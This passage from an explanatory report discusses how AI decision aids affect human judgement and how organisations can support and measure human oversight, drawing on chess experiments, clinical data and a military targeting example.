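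A system can also flag when a decision needs thought without recommending what to do. Poulidis, Ge and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Action vs. attention signals for human-AI collaboration* with about 300 chess players from 55 countries, 36 of whom held master titles. The players played some games without help, some in which the AI revealed the best move at certain critical moments, and some in which it only flagged those moments.

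Giving players the move and only flagging the critical moment both led to better results than no help. Being given the move improved the decision at that moment more than a flag did, but players then made more mistakes on later moves and took longer over them. Players who got only a flag played better afterwards. A flag gave experts over 70% of the benefit of being given the move, but gave novices less.

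Poulidis and colleagues think that receiving the answer interrupts players' thinking and reduces their effort, which leaves them unprepared for what follows. The difficulty of the new position may also explain some of the mistakes. *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions* (Narayanan, Panjwani and colleagues) points out that a chess engine's best move assumes perfect play afterwards, which a person may not manage. It suggests recommending moves that the individual player can follow up well. This might prevent mistakes caused by hard positions, but it wouldn't restore a player's concentration.

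The officer's decision is also the first of several. If she accepts "block the bridge" without working out why, she may be slow to respond when the column turns towards a ford. A flag showing that reports disagree about who is in the rear vehicles would make her look at the evidence she needs for both decisions.

Responding to a flag takes thinking time, so Poulidis and colleagues recommend that the system name the action when speed matters most, as when two aircraft are about to collide. Flags also depend on the system identifying the moments that matter, which a chess engine does extremely well. A targeting system that flags some columns and misses others may lead officers to treat an unflagged column as safe.

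### Support for overseers

Mitchell and colleagues argue that overseeing AI weakens the abilities people need to oversee it, so developers and employers should design for the overseer as carefully as they design the system. The table gives examples of the support they propose. They discuss the risks of monitoring staff, but most of the other drawbacks and failures in the table are inferences.

| Type of support | Examples | Main cost | How it could fail |
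|---|---|---|---|
| Friction before approval | Recording a view first, choosing when to see the AI's output, stating what evidence would change one's mind | Time on every decision | People give stock answers |
| Fewer, better-chosen approvals | Asking only about consequential actions, reviewing related actions together | Design work, longer reviews | A serious action falls outside the rules |
| Monitoring | Tracking review times and overrides, planting known errors | Surveillance of staff | People work to the measure, or managers use it to rate them |
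| Training | Regular work without AI, learning to notice fatigue | Working hours | Exercises become too easy or predictable |
| Workload | Breaks, rotation, shifts | More staff | The next person lacks context |
| Roles | Separating overseers from people who gain by approval, dropping output targets | Slower output | Separate overseers know less about the work |

The proposals draw on earlier research, but the paper doesn't test them together. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) finds the same weakness in most of the field's work, which is either conceptual or based on artificial checking tasks.

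Mitchell and colleagues make a good case for measures that still work when the overseer's judgement has worsened. A tired officer may click past a question about her assumptions, but a rota ends her shift even if she doesn't notice she is tired. These measures are also the hardest to combine with staff cuts, and organisations often buy the software in order to cut staff.

They also consider the objection that people will adapt, just as people learned to use search engines sensibly. They reply that people evaluate a search engine's results but authorise an AI agent's actions, and that agents are changing too fast for people to catch up. The first point is convincing for agents that act quickly, but weaker for a system that only summarises, since people can evaluate a summary much as they would a search result.

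### Measuring effective control

An organisation may need to know whether its staff can really change outcomes, if only to meet legal oversight duties. Many would start with the override rate, the share of recommendations that people reject, although the same rate can result from very different decisions. Suppose three officers each review 100 recommendations, of which 90 are right. A decision is right only if the officer accepts a right recommendation or rejects a wrong one.

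| Officer | Wrong recommendations rejected | Right recommendations rejected | Override rate | Wrong decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 of 10 | 0 of 90 | 10% | 0 |
| B | 5 of 10 | 5 of 90 | 10% | 10 |
| C | 1 of 10 | 9 of 90 | 10% | 18 |

An officer who approved everything would make ten wrong decisions, so B's review adds nothing and C's makes the results worse. Changes in the override rate over time are just as hard to interpret. Mitchell and colleagues suggest watching for a fall in disagreement as a sign that people are deferring to the system. But if the system improved until 97 of its 100 recommendations were right, officer A's override rate would fall to 3% even though she was as careful as before.

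Knowing how many overrides proved right is more useful. Sometimes later events show this. If the officer blocks the bridge instead of striking and soldiers then find families in the vehicles, her override was right. Otherwise, a panel can review the case without knowing which choice came from the software. This takes experts' time, and a panel that works from the same summary will miss whatever the summary left out. Reviewers should also check some approvals, because a record of correct overrides doesn't include errors that nobody challenged.

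Another measure is how often people add an option that the system didn't offer. *AI-Assisted Clinical Decision Support Versus Standard Teleconsultation in Adult Medicine*, a systematic review, describes 102,059 online primary care visits in which clinicians chose a diagnosis from the AI's list 84.2% of the time. They could see the list when they chose, so the figure could reflect a good list or clinicians who didn't look beyond it. In a sample of cases, the organisation could have people write down their own options before seeing the list, then count how many good ones the system missed. If staff were rewarded for the number of options they added, they would probably add weak ones.

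Seeded test cases, in which someone plants a known error, directly measure how many errors people catch. The test set also needs correct recommendations, or an officer could get a perfect score by rejecting everything. Some cases should leave a decisive fact out of the summary but keep it in the sources, since ordinary planted errors test only whether people notice what is on the screen. Small tests are imprecise. If an officer catches 12 of 20 errors, her measured rate is 60%, but her true rate could plausibly be between 36% and 81%. Tests also take up working time, and people who recognise them may be more careful than usual. Because a missed error in a real strike could kill someone, tests of strike decisions should be run in exercises.

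The organisation also needs to test people without the tool, because good results with it can hide a loss of skill. Greengrass proposes pairing records of how clinicians reason when they use AI with their later performance without it, to show whether those who keep doing more of the thinking keep more of their skill. When the tool improves care, past or simulated cases are safer for such tests than real patients.

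Greengrass would keep records of people's reasoning separate from evaluations of their competence, because clinicians may hide their doubts if they expect to be judged on those records. That protects honest reporting, but a commander would need a separate test to find out which officers can still overrule the system.
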